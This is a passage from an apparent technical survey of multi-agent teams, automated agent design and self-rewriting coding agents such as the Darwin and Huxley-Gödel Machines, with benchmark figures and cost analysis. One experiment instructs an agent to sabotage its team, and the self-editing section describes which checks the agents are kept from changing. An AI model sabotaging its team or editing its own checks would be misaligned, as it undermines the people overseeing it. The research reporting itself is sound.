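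The second task is to make the smallest classifier for handwritten digits that is at least 99.4% accurate. In 96 hours, a team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents made a 1,957-byte classifier, while the best of four solo agents reached 3,160 bytes. One agent on the team found a compact network design, and the other three adopted it within ten minutes and improved different parts of it. Later, an agent whose version had fallen behind combined it with a teammate's better final layer and took the lead. The team's classifier was also smaller than the best known human solution, which was 2,461 bytes, but Park and colleagues produced that figure themselves by retraining and compressing an open-source model. There was only one team run, so the size of the team's lead over solo agents is uncertain.

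Qu and colleagues measured how often agents reuse others' work. In their main test, a task from Anthropic, agents write a program that runs in as few processor cycles as possible. The previous best was 1,363 cycles. One Opus 4.6 agent reached 1,350, and four agents that shared findings reached 1,103. The four agents made 596 evaluations and the single agent made 56, so much of the gain could come from extra work. However, agents that shared findings also beat the best of four independent runs on all three tasks where Qu and colleagues compared the two.

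In the four-agent run, 36% of attempts started from another agent's program. These attempts set a new record 17% of the time, compared with 9% for all attempts, and they produced two-thirds of the records. This may be partly because agents tend to copy the best program available, and any improvement on that is a record. A single agent also benefits from keeping notes. When the researchers stopped it from writing notes and reusable procedures, its result worsened from 1,350 cycles to 1,601.

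CORAL's results on tile packing show why a solo baseline needs plenty of time. One agent scored 0.802, while four agents scored 0.842, or 0.894 with web search. Park and colleagues ran 12 solo Opus agents for up to 72 hours without the internet, and the best scored 0.893.

### Progress in stages

Park and colleagues explain the gains with a simple model in which a task has several stages and a score shows when an agent has completed one. Independent agents each have to complete every stage, so the group's time is the shortest of their total times. In a team, everyone moves on as soon as one agent completes a stage, so the team's time is the sum of the shortest times for each stage.

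Suppose a task has five stages, each takes one agent an hour on average, and a breakthrough is equally likely at every moment. A solo agent finishes within two hours about 5% of the time, and at least one of five solo agents does so 24% of the time. A team of five that shares each breakthrough needs only 12 minutes per stage on average and finishes within two hours 97% of the time. If the task instead has a single stage that takes a solo agent five hours on average, the chance that at least one of five agents finishes within two hours is 86% whether or not they work as a team, because they have nothing to share until one of them has solved the whole task.

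The model assumes that agents can share progress without overhead and still search independently afterwards. If the five agents copy one another so closely that they are only as effective as two independent agents, their chance of finishing the five-stage task within two hours drops from 97% to 37%.

Terminal-Bench resembles the one-stage case because the official tests run only after the agents stop. Some tasks offer partial checks along the way, but these can miss errors. A single Sonnet 4.6 agent solved 52.5% of the 89 tasks, pairs that shared findings solved 60.7%, and the better of two independent agents solved 62.4%. Sharing and independent pairs differed by fewer than two tasks, so there is no sign that sharing helped or hurt. The sharing pairs were also at a disadvantage because they submitted one joint result per task, while the independent agents submitted two and a task counted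 as solved if either passed.

According to Park and colleagues' summary of Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents that coordinated their search for software vulnerabilities found more of them than independent agents did, but also used more tokens and searched more of the code. In the code that both groups searched, they used about the same number of tokens per vulnerability. This fits the model if most vulnerabilities are unrelated, since finding one then does little to speed up the search for the next.

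### Ten teams of ten

A builder with 100 agents could run them all independently, put them in one large team, or run several small teams and keep the best team's result. Wang and colleagues compared these options on 12 tasks, which ranged from writing fast graphics-chip programs to writing formal proofs. For each task, they ran about 100 solo agents and ten teams of ten, all using Qwen3.8-27B. Team members could post to a shared forum and read it at any time. They worked for 12 hours, except on one hacking task that lasted six.

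Ten teams of ten agents beat 100 solo agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. Their average lead across all 12 was 27%, and the median was 13%. More than half of the average lead comes from Carleson Formalization, a task in which agents fill in missing proofs in a mathematical project. The best team completed 54.8% of the proofs, and the best solo agent completed 19.0%. Sharing probably helps so much there because agents can copy each other's finished proofs straight into their own files. A single team of ten beat the best of ten solo agents on 8 of the 12 tasks, with a median lead of 5.5%.

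### Mean plus spread

A simple formula shows when sampling teams beats sampling agents. Suppose an attempt's score is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The score is then μ + σ × Z, where Z is a random number from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best of N attempts is the one with the highest Z, so the expected best score is

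μ + σ × a_N,

where a_N is the expected highest value among N standard normal numbers. It is 0 for one attempt, 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. An attempt can be the work of one agent or of a whole team. With 100 agents, a builder gets a hundred solo attempts, ten attempts by teams of ten, or one attempt by a team of 100.

On Graph Node Classification, agents train a model to label the points of a network. Solo agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula predicts

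- for 100 solo agents: 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 ≈ 81.7
- for ten teams of ten: 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 ≈ 92.1

The measured values were 81.5 and 95.1. Having ten attempts instead of a hundred lowers the expected best score by 2.51 − 1.54 = 0.97 standard deviations. If both methods have the same spread, teams therefore win whenever the average team is more than 0.97 standard deviations better than the average agent. Here the average team was better by 2.3 of the solo agents' standard deviations. With a budget of 1,000 agents, the required lead falls to 0.73 because a_N grows more slowly as N increases.

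Both sides had the same number of agent-hours, but team members used between 1.0 and 2.2 times as many tokens as solo agents, depending on the task. Doubling the number of solo agents to 200 would raise a_N only to 2.75 and the predicted best score on Graph Node Classification to 84.5, so the teams would still win there. On tasks where the teams led by only a few percent, the extra tokens could matter.

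### Where the formula goes wrong

On 9 of the 12 tasks, the formula correctly predicted whether teams or solo agents would do better, but some of its predictions were far off. The table compares its predictions, calculated from the measured means and standard deviations, with the actual results. Each task has its own scale, and higher is better.

| Task | 100 solo agents, predicted | 100 solo agents, measured | Ten teams of ten, predicted | Ten teams of ten, measured |
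|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph Node Classification | 81.7 | 81.5 | 92.1 | 95.1 |
| Carleson Formalization | 14.8 | 19.0 | 47.4 | 54.8 |
| KDA Chunk Forward (graphics-chip program) | 15.5 | 11.8 | 15.6 | 16.5 |
| Ad Placement Optimization | 106.9 | 77.3 | 77.1 | 77.8 |
| Multiscale Cantilever (structural design) | 14.3 | 11.5 | 11.8 | 11.7 |

On Ad Placement Optimization, the formula predicts a score of 106.9 for the best of 100 solo agents, although the maximum is 100. Many solo agents failed badly, which raised the standard deviation, and a larger standard deviation raises the predicted best score even when low scores caused it. On KDA Chunk Forward, solo agents' scores cluster just below 12 and seem to have an upper limit, which the normal distribution lacks. In both cases the formula overestimates the best solo score, so it underestimates what teams add.

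A builder can estimate μ and σ from a small pilot, but should also look at the highest scores. If several solo agents have stopped at almost the same score, running more of them will probably add little, whatever the standard deviation.

The advantage of teams also depends on the model. When Wang and colleagues repeated eight of the tasks with the stronger DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams led at every budget on three, tied on three and did slightly worse on Carleson Formalization. On the hacking task, solo agents led until both methods reached the maximum score. When a strong agent can do well on an easy task alone, a team has little to improve. Teams can also do worse on very hard tasks, because the agents have few successes to share. On Kimi-Linear Decode, almost every Qwen attempt scored zero, and solo agents did better than teams.

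### Why one large team does worse

A team of 100 makes only one attempt, and a_1 is 0, so it gains nothing from picking the best of several attempts. To win, its average score has to be higher than the average best score of ten smaller teams. Wang and colleagues compared one team of 100 with ten teams of ten on four tasks, and the ten teams did better on all four, by 8% to 30%. Average scores also fell on all four tasks when the team grew from 64 agents to 100.

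Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to copying. On a task to locate a source of groundwater pollution, one agent in a team of nine posted a new best answer, and six of its eight teammates resubmitted it within ten minutes. Eight of the nine finished with the same score. When one of several small teams settles on a solution like this, the others keep looking elsewhere, but a single team of 100 has no other teams to do that.

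This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Each team of 100 was run only once or twice. Smaller teams also saw a list of every forum post, while agents in teams of 64 and 100 saw only the newest 100 posts and any they hadn't read, so a worse forum may explain part of the drop. Before that point, the largest teams weren't always the worst choice. Two teams of 50 both got a perfect score on Graph Node Classification. OpenAI's run with 10,000 agents also shows that very large groups can produce important results, though it doesn't show that they do so efficiently.

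The best team size also depends on the budget. Wang and colleagues tried every team size up to ten on eight tasks. With 20 or 30 agents in total, teams of two to six did best on six of those tasks. That budget allows only two or three attempts by teams of ten. With 100 agents, ten is a reasonable starting size.

### Why a manager lowered scores

Wang and colleagues also tested teams with a manager instead of a forum. The manager assigned work to nine other agents, which reported back to it and couldn't see one another's findings. These teams did worse than both forum teams and solo agents at every budget on the three tasks reported. On the groundwater task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average forum team scored 76.5. Workers had to wait for assignments, and a useful result reached the others only if the manager passed it on. The manager's own solution didn't count,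 so each team also had one fewer agent working on the task.

In Kim and colleagues' study, by contrast, teams with an orchestrator that checked the work failed less often than independent agents, probably because nothing else checked the answers. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a scorer already judged the solutions, so the manager added delay without adding a check. That experiment tested only one manager design, and a manager might do better if its workers could still read a shared forum.

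Leaders rarely emerged on their own. One agent gave most of the instructions throughout in only 5 of 707 forum runs. In one of these, an agent took over the planning minutes after a teammate's breakthrough, divided up the next experiments and told that teammate to wait. The teammate obeyed and was mostly idle for about 50 minutes. The team finished fourth out of ten teams of its size.

### Teams without a score

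When no scorer can determine which agent is right, agents have to judge one another's claims. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of four agents on exercises from research on human groups. In one, the team ranks 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the Moon. The researchers gave one agent expert information about the items, then used the prompt to tell the others who the expert was and urge them to defer. After four rounds of discussion, the team's ranking had 82% more error than the expert's. On a similar exercise about a fire at sea, the figure was 59%.

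The transcripts show agents compromising. In one, the expert explained why a portable heater would be of little use, and a teammate proposed a compromise position in the ranking. On the Moon exercise, teams did better when the other agents deferred to the expert more often and worse when they compromised more often. Larger teams also did worse relative to the expert. These experiments used two older, low-cost models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, so newer models may defer more readily.

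Pappu and colleagues also report that, on five question-answering benchmarks, teams of different, mostly stronger models scored 6.3% to 41.1% lower than an ideal selector that picks a right answer whenever any member has one. Compared with the best single model, the teams scored 0.5 to 2 points lower on four benchmarks and 10.5 points lower on the fifth. With 100 questions per benchmark, a gap of one or two points is within the noise. When the prompt named the model with the most expertise on each question, the teams beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, but a real user wouldn't have that information.

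One advantage of compromising is that it limits the damage a single saboteur can do. When one member was given the worst possible ranking and told to sabotage the team, the final ranking was hardly any worse.

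## Automatic redesign of an agent by a fixed designer

Extra attempts and teammates help with one task at a time. A builder can instead spend the compute on improving an agent for a whole class of tasks. In the earlier example of self-modification, an agent wrote itself a tool for printing only the failing tests. Here a second agent, the designer, makes such changes. It can rewrite the first agent's prompts, tools, workflow or rules for spending compute, but it does not change itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such changes as typically faster and easier to undo than retraining the model.

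The search usually runs as a loop:

1. The designer proposes a new version of the agent.
2. That version attempts a set of development tasks, and a verifier scores the results.
3. The system stores the version's code, scores and logs.
4. The designer reads what is in the store and proposes the next version.
5. After the last round, the builder picks the version with the best score and runs it once on tasks that played no part in the search.

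This resembles evolutionary search over programs, except that scoring a single candidate means running an agent on every development task.

### The first automatic designs

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) named the approach in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS). Most earlier systems revised only prompts, while theirs could write a whole agent in code. GPT-4 designed the agents, which ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5. A framework of under 100 lines handled the calls to the model, so GPT-4 only had to write a function that takes a question and returns an answer. The store started with standard human-made designs, such as a vote over several answers and a debate between copies of the model.

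After 30 rounds, the best design scored 79.4 on unseen reading-comprehension questions, compared with 65.8 for the best human design. On mathematics the scores were 53.4% and 39.0%. On graduate-level science they were 34.6% and 31.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Hu and colleagues suggest that a better design can't make up for knowledge the model lacks. The designs found on mathematics also worked on other tasks. The best of them scored 71.9 on reading comprehension, higher than the human designs but lower than the design made for reading.

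One such search cost $300 to $500 in tokens, according to emptysqua.re's *review automated design of agentic systems*. Hu and colleagues optimised only for accuracy, so their results don't show whether the human designs would have done as well with the same compute per question.

### What the designer learns from earlier versions

*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) repeated the search to test whether the store of earlier designs helps. When the designer saw all earlier designs, as in the original method, the resulting agents averaged 52.2 on four test sets. When it always saw only the seven starting designs, they averaged 55.9. The original search therefore did worse than best-of-N applied to designs. Showing the designer the seven best designs so far gave 55.2. Each figure is an average of three runs, so 55.9 and 55.2 are probably too close to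 tell apart.

Later methods give the designer more than a design's code and score, which don't show why the design failed. GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) revises only the prompts. In each round, it runs the current prompts on a few training tasks and gives a model the logs, the scores and any comments from the scorer, such as a compiler's error message. The model works out what went wrong and rewrites one prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same tasks, GEPA scores it on a larger validation set and adds it to the store.

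To choose which prompt to revise, GEPA finds the prompts with the highest score on each validation task, discards any that another prompt matches or beats on every task, and picks among the rest in proportion to the number of tasks they lead. A prompt that alone solves a few difficult tasks can therefore be chosen even if its average is lower. On four benchmarks, this rule gained 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the prompt with the best average.

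With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average score on six benchmarks from 53.0 to 65.2, for $86 in total. The largest gain, from 38 to 69, was on questions that require two searches. The original prompt for the second search was a single line asking for a query, and GEPA's version explained that the query should look for whatever the first search had missed. Some of these gains therefore come from very basic starting prompts. On Qwen3 8B, GEPA scored 54.9, compared with 48.9 for a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights. GEPA used about 1,800 to 7,100 runs per benchmark, and reinforcement learning used 24,000. Reinforcement learning did better on competition mathematics.

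*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lets the designer rewrite the whole harness and keeps the code, scores and full logs of every earlier version in a folder. One evaluation can produce 10 million tokens of logs, far more than fits in a context window, so the designer, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, searches the folder with ordinary commands. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files per round. On text classification, the median harness scored 34.6% on the development tasks when the designer saw only code and scores, 34.9% when it also saw summaries, and 50.0% when it could read the raw logs. The best harness found with access to the raw logs scored 56.7%, compared with 44.2% for the best from independent proposals. A store of earlier versions can therefore help, provided it contains the evidence needed to diagnose failures.

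A typical search tried about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds and took a few hours. On unseen text-classification examples, the chosen harness scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for the best human design, and used less than a quarter of the context. For olympiad-level mathematics, the designer wrote a harness that looks up similar problems in a collection of solved ones. It raised the average score of five models on unseen problems from 34.1% to 38.8%, though a standard keyword search over the same collection gave 37.5%.

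### AutoTTS: testing rules on stored reasoning

These searches use compute mainly to run every candidate on every task. *LLMs Improving LLMs* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with AutoTTS, a system that designs rules for allocating compute on mathematics problems. A rule determines when to start another reasoning path, extend an existing one, check its current answer, drop it, or stop and answer.

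Before the search, the researchers generated 128 reasoning paths for each problem and model. They cut each path every 500 tokens and recorded the answer the model would give at that point. Testing a rule then requires only reading these records. Suppose a rule starts eight paths, extends each to 2,000 tokens and stops because six of them agree. The program counts 16,000 tokens and compares the rule's answer with the correct one, without calling the model. The Decoder's *Researchers let Claude Code discover AI scaling algorithms* notes that thousands of variants could run this way. The search needed only five rounds, with Claude Code as the designer. This method can only test rules that use what the records contain. A rule that asked the model to criticise one of its paths would need new text.

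The rule that the search found tracks confidence in the leading answer among finished paths. It stops only if a moving average of this confidence is high and isn't falling. At the most cautious setting, each new reading counts for 30% of the average, so a single jump from 0.80 to 0.99 raises the average only to

0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.99 ≈ 0.86,

well short of the 0.97 needed to stop. If confidence stalls, the rule opens new paths. Paths that agree with the leading answer get extra steps, and the rule drops a path only after it has disagreed for several rounds in a row.

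The designer worked with problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and four Qwen3 models. The table shows averages over the same models on two later competitions. A single setting controls how much compute the rule uses.

| Rule | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over 64 paths | 45.2 | 1,083,000 |
| Adaptive voting (adds paths until the majority is clear) | 45.2 | 507,000 |
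| AutoTTS, low setting | 45.3 | 331,000 |
| AutoTTS, high setting | 47.1 | 622,000 |

At the low setting, AutoTTS uses 69% fewer tokens than the 64-path vote, the comparison that Zheng and colleagues emphasise. It uses 35% fewer than adaptive voting, a human-designed method that is the more useful baseline. The averages also combine models with different results. At the low setting, Qwen3-1.7B gained 4.3 points over the 64-path vote, while the other three models lost up to 1.8. The rule transferred reasonably well to a model from another family and to science questions. On the science questions, it scored 41.6% using 151,000 tokens, while adaptive voting scored 41.0% using 186,000.

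### When a search pays for itself

The five rounds cost $39.90 and took 160 minutes. A builder pays that once, however often the rule is used afterwards. If the new design is as accurate as the old one and cheaper to run, the search pays for itself after

search cost ÷ saving per task

tasks. Compared with the 64-path vote, AutoTTS at the low setting saves about 752,000 tokens per problem. At an assumed price of $0.20 per million tokens, that is $0.15, so the $39.90 comes back after about 265 problems.

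But generating the stored paths adds to the search cost. Judging by the length of the paths in the 64-path vote, 128 paths per problem for 30 problems and four models come to about 230 million tokens, or $46 at the same price. Including them raises the break-even point to about 570 problems. A builder who already uses adaptive voting saves only 176,000 tokens per problem and needs about 2,400 problems to break even. Starting from rules found earlier can lower the search cost. *From Pareto to Preference* (2026) does this when it designs rules for users with different needs.

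Often the new design is more accurate but also more expensive to run. El and colleagues therefore compare the cost per correct answer. If the old design costs c per task and is right a fraction a of the time, and the new one costs c′ and is right a fraction a′ of the time, the break-even number of tasks is

search cost ÷ (c × a′ ÷ a − c′).

If the expression in brackets is zero or negative, the search never pays for itself. This happens whenever the cost per task rises proportionally at least as much as accuracy. In their experiments, the search paid for itself after about 15,000 questions on two of the four benchmarks and never on the other two. On one of those two, a mathematics benchmark, the best method raised accuracy from 38.4% to 53.5%, a relative gain of 39%. The new agents must therefore have cost at least about 39% more per question. Someone who values a correct answer at far more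 than it costs to produce may still want the new agents.

A new model can also end a design's useful life early. A search that needs 15,000 tasks to break even is a loss if the company switches models after 5,000 and the design no longer helps.

### Designs that fit only the development tasks

A designer that reads the logs of the same tasks for many rounds can raise the score with changes that help only on those tasks. In the calendar library, it might add "check the second copy of the leap-year rule" to the agent's prompt, which helps with that bug and no other. *EMHO* (2026), which evolves harnesses for agents that navigate and handle objects, reports several runs where later rounds maintained or raised the score on development tasks while the score on held-out tasks levelled off or fell.

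Luck also inflates the best score, as it did for the developer choosing among 20 equally good prompts. With 60 equally good harnesses and the same variation between runs, the best will appear about 3.5 points better than average. On Terminal-Bench 2, Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks to search for a harness and to report its results. With Opus 4.6, their harness scored 76.4% and one of the two human designs they started from scored 74.7%, a difference of one or two tasks. They checked the code for rules that mentioned particular tasks, but that doesn't remove the effect of luck.

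A sound test needs three sets of tasks: one whose logs the designer reads, one for choosing the winner, and one that nobody uses until the end. GEPA uses all three. Its smallest gain with Qwen3 8B, from 36.9 to 38.6, was on IFBench, where the test set contains kinds of instruction that are absent from the other two sets. When the search always revised the best prompt so far, the IFBench score was 30.4, lower than with no search.

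How varied the test tasks should be depends on the tasks the agent will be used for. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a designer evolved a harness on three system-optimisation tasks. The gain was largest on those three and carried over to similar tasks and to another model, but not clearly to unrelated tasks. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) mixes five benchmarks in every training batch for this reason, although in that paper the agent revises itself.

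Running designs with a different model can show which ones compensate for the original model's weaknesses. On a set of visual puzzles, Hu and colleagues' best design for GPT-3.5 scored 38.7% with Claude Sonnet, slightly less than a simple human design at 39.3%. Another design, which was slightly worse with GPT-3.5, scored 48.3% with Claude Sonnet. The first design relied on an elaborate feedback procedure, which Hu and colleagues think GPT-3.5 needed because it judged its own answers poorly.

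Builders can also restrict what the designer may change. Zheng and colleagues required every rule to derive all its thresholds from a single setting. Without this restriction, the designer produced a rule that used 84% fewer tokens and was 4.1 points less accurate on average. They attribute the drop to overfitting, but accuracy also fell by 4.5 points on the development problems, so the rule may instead have used too few tokens. *HarnessCompass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) rejects any edit that names a particular task or test. Starting from a harness with a single command-line tool, it raised GPT-5.4's score on SWE-bench Verified from 54% to 66% in five rounds. The gain would probably have been smaller if it had started from a mature harness. The researchers report that the redesigned harness also helped on held-out tasks and with other models.

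### Redesign or more attempts

The compute used to search for a better harness could instead be used for more attempts with the original one. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with three models, giving each approach five runs per task. When test results were available, five independent attempts with the original harness solved 82.0% of tasks on average, compared with 79.0% for five attempts in which a designer revised the harness between rounds. With one attempt, the final harness solved 69.7%, barely more than the original's 67.6%, even though the search had used the same tasks.

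Five rounds with one run per task is a short search. Dividing all of its compute among 89 tasks also overstates the compute per task for a harness that might be used on thousands. But reuse matters only if the harness helps on new tasks, and Wang and colleagues found that the improvements generalised poorly.

They got better results in games. With equal budgets, revising the harness for each game beat repeatedly revising the agent's play by 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and by 11% on a second set of games. These games have unfamiliar rules and give a score at every stage, so the designer gets useful feedback long before the agent wins. But a harness made for one game has few later uses, so its benefit in that game has to justify the compute spent on designing it.

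## Agents that rewrite their own code

The designers in the previous section stay the same no matter how many agents they improve. An agent that edits its own harness can also change how well it makes the next edit. For example, a coding agent that writes itself a better tool for editing files can use it on the calendar library and then on its own code. If better agents make better edits, gains could compound, and compute spent on early edits would reduce the compute needed for later ones.

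### From proof to testing

The best-known theoretical design is the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. As Wang, Piękos and colleagues explain in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026), it searches for formal proofs about its own code while it works. It changes its code only after proving that the change will raise its expected utility, a measure of how well it will achieve its goal. The proof has to account for the time spent searching. The machine runs only once, so it can't restart if a change turns out badly.

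An agent built on a language model can't feasibly produce such proofs. To prove that adding a tool that runs the tests would help, the calendar agent would have to predict how its model will use the tool on bugs it hasn't seen. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, note that a testing tool designed for one setup may confuse an agent in another. Their system therefore runs the changed agent on a benchmark and checks its score. This is practical, but it doesn't guarantee that the change is an improvement. A score is noisy, covers only the tasks in the benchmark, and doesn't directly measure how good the agent's later edits will be.

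Older systems also relied on results instead of proofs. Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules but needed its user to interpret the results and remove bad rules. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm undid any series of self-modifications unless the rate of reward rose afterward.

Three systems applied the idea to language models. STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer (2024), revises a program that improves other programs, and scores that program on the solutions it produces. Gödel Agent (2024) is a single system that both solves tasks and modifies itself, but the tasks don't always require the skills used in self-modification. The Self-Improving Coding Agent, or SICA (2025), narrows the tasks to programming, so an agent that gets better at its tasks should also get better at editing itself.

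### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) also edits coding agents, but it keeps an archive of earlier versions instead of building only on the best one. It starts with one simple agent that has two tools. One runs commands, and the other can view or overwrite whole files but can't change a single line. Each iteration has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
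2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, along with the failed patch, the hidden tests and their results. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks and, if it still works, 50 more. On SWE-bench Verified, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140.
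5. The system adds the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (a − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + n),

where a is the share of tasks it solved and n is the number of its working children. The first factor favours high scores and the second favours agents that the search has rarely used. Suppose the archive holds three agents. One solved 50% of its tasks and has four children, so its weight is 0.5 ÷ 5 = 0.10. The others solved 40% and 20% and have no children, so their weights are 0.27 and 0.05. The system picks the 40% agent about 65% of the time, the 50% agent 24% of the time and the 20% agent 11% of the time.

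The search can build on versions that perform worse than the ones they came from. In the SWE-bench run, two of the final agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

The agents can't edit the selection formula, the archive or the tests. The instructions for o1 are also fixed, so the search for improvements still follows a procedure written by humans.

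### What 80 iterations gained

After 80 iterations, the score on a subset of SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. A second run, on the Polyglot benchmark of exercises in several programming languages, raised the score on the full benchmark from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents wrote a tool for viewing selected lines of a file and another for replacing a given piece of text. They also added retries for when a patch was empty or changed only the tests, and a step that makes several attempts and has a model choose one.

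Part of the gain therefore comes from best-of-N inside the harness. Zhang and colleagues confirm that the better agents cost more to run than the first one, but they don't report how the first agent would have done with the same compute per task.

They compared the full system with three simpler versions. The Polyglot figures here are for the 50 tasks used in the search.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified subset (%) | Polyglot subset (%) |
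|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| The best agent so far makes every edit, as in SICA | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

Without an archive, one bad edit hampers all later ones, and the system made almost no progress. Letting agents edit themselves seems to have added about 10 points over a fixed editor. It also raised the share of child agents that could still edit code from 32.5% to 51.3%, which suggests the improved agents made fewer damaging edits.

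The versions ran for the same number of iterations but did not have equal budgets. The full SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the run with a fixed editor and the run without an archive cost about $10,000 each. With the full run's budget, the builder could have run the fixed-editor version twice and kept the better result. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its result on that benchmark is repeatable. The simpler versions have no repeat runs, so the size of the full system's advantage is uncertain.

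The new harness helped some models much more than others. It raised the SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 23.0% to 33.0% with o3-mini. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used to evolve it. However, the agent evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini gained only 1.3 points on that benchmark with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence that the improvements work across models, but the two Polyglot gains are so small that they could be due to chance. The harness evolved on Polyglot may mostly have made up for weaknesses of o3-mini.

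These results are from 2025 and used an older model and a starting harness in which the model had to overwrite a whole file to change one line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored no higher in that harness than its predecessor, so the harness was probably limiting both models' scores. SWE-bench Verified is also no longer a useful test of current models. OpenAI said in February 2026 that models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, and that many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

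### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that solves more tasks will also make better edits. Wang, Piękos and colleagues tested this by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. The correlation between that best score and the measure that guides the Darwin Gödel Machine's search was only 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot.

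The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) rates an agent by the share of tests passed by the agent and all its descendants together. Suppose every agent attempts 60 tasks. Agent A solves 30 and its two children solve 20 each, while agent B solves 24 and its children solve 33 and 36. The Darwin Gödel Machine would choose A almost twice as often as B. But A's family solved 70 of 180 tasks, or 39%, and B's solved 93, or 52%, so HGM favours B. This measure correlated with the best descendant's score at 0.78 and 0.63, even after the researchers left out the branch containing that descendant.

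The system also tests one agent on one task at a time, so it can stop testing a bad agent early. It creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. With 800 tests, this allows about 55 agents, with fewer than 15 tests each on average. At 60 tests per agent, 800 tests would cover only 13 agents.

Wang and colleagues gave three systems the same starting agent, the same models and 800 tests on each benchmark.

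| System | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks (%) | CPU-hours | Polyglot subset (%) | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0 | – | 20.3 | – |
| SICA | 50.0 | did not finish | 25.4 | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3 | 1,231 | 27.1 | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7 | 517 | 30.5 | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved two more tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine on each benchmark, a difference that could easily be luck. It used far fewer CPU-hours, but some of that saving comes from running edits and tests in parallel without waiting for one another. CPU-hours also don't include the cost of the models' tokens.

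A longer run with GPT-5 mini used 8,000 tests and raised the score on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks from 53.2% to 61.4%. A comparison on 207 tasks from a related benchmark is more informative because the search did not use them. The evolved agent solved 40.1% of these tasks, up from 34.8% for the starting agent. SWE-agent, a leading human-designed harness, solved 39.6% with the same model, one task fewer than the evolved agent.

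The system could make the same choices as the original Gödel machine if it knew exactly how good an agent's best descendant would turn out to be. The proof of this assumes that finding proofs uses no resources, that every edit uses the same amount and that only the final agent matters. It doesn't show that a rating based on a few hundred tests would lead to similar choices.

### Spending less on testing

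In the Darwin Gödel Machine, running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. In *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026) test fewer agents by having a model judge which edit in a pair is better. A statistical model turns the wins and losses into a strength score for each edit, and only the most promising agents are run on the benchmark. Fu et al. report better results than earlier self-editing systems on the full Polyglot benchmark, at lower cost and in less time. However, the judging model may prefer edits that look well written but don't improve the agent.

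*Mendel Gödel Machine* tries to make more use of each test result. Earlier systems usually base an edit on one failed task, which can lead to a narrow fix. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also let an agent compare its logs from several tasks, or study how an agent from another branch of the archive handled the same task. They show in theory and in simulation that this speeds up progress, assuming the benefits of separate changes add up. But real changes to a harness can interfere with one another. For example, a tool that prints only failing tests would break another tool that needs the full log.

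*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) examines whether agents can decide which changes to keep without benchmark scores. Its agents explore varied changes, inspect the code and combine the compatible parts. This avoids fitting the agent to one benchmark during the search, but a builder still needs a benchmark at the end to find out whether the changes helped.

Live-SWE-agent builds tools during a task, so it doesn't need a separate $22,000 search beforehand. Halfway through the calendar repair, for example, such an agent could write the tool that prints only the failing tests. The tool can suit the task exactly, but the agent has to spend compute building tools for each task, and if it discards them afterwards, it may write the same one again for every bug. Building tools during the task therefore makes more sense than an advance search when tasks vary, but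 not when many are similar.

### Editing the procedure that produces edits

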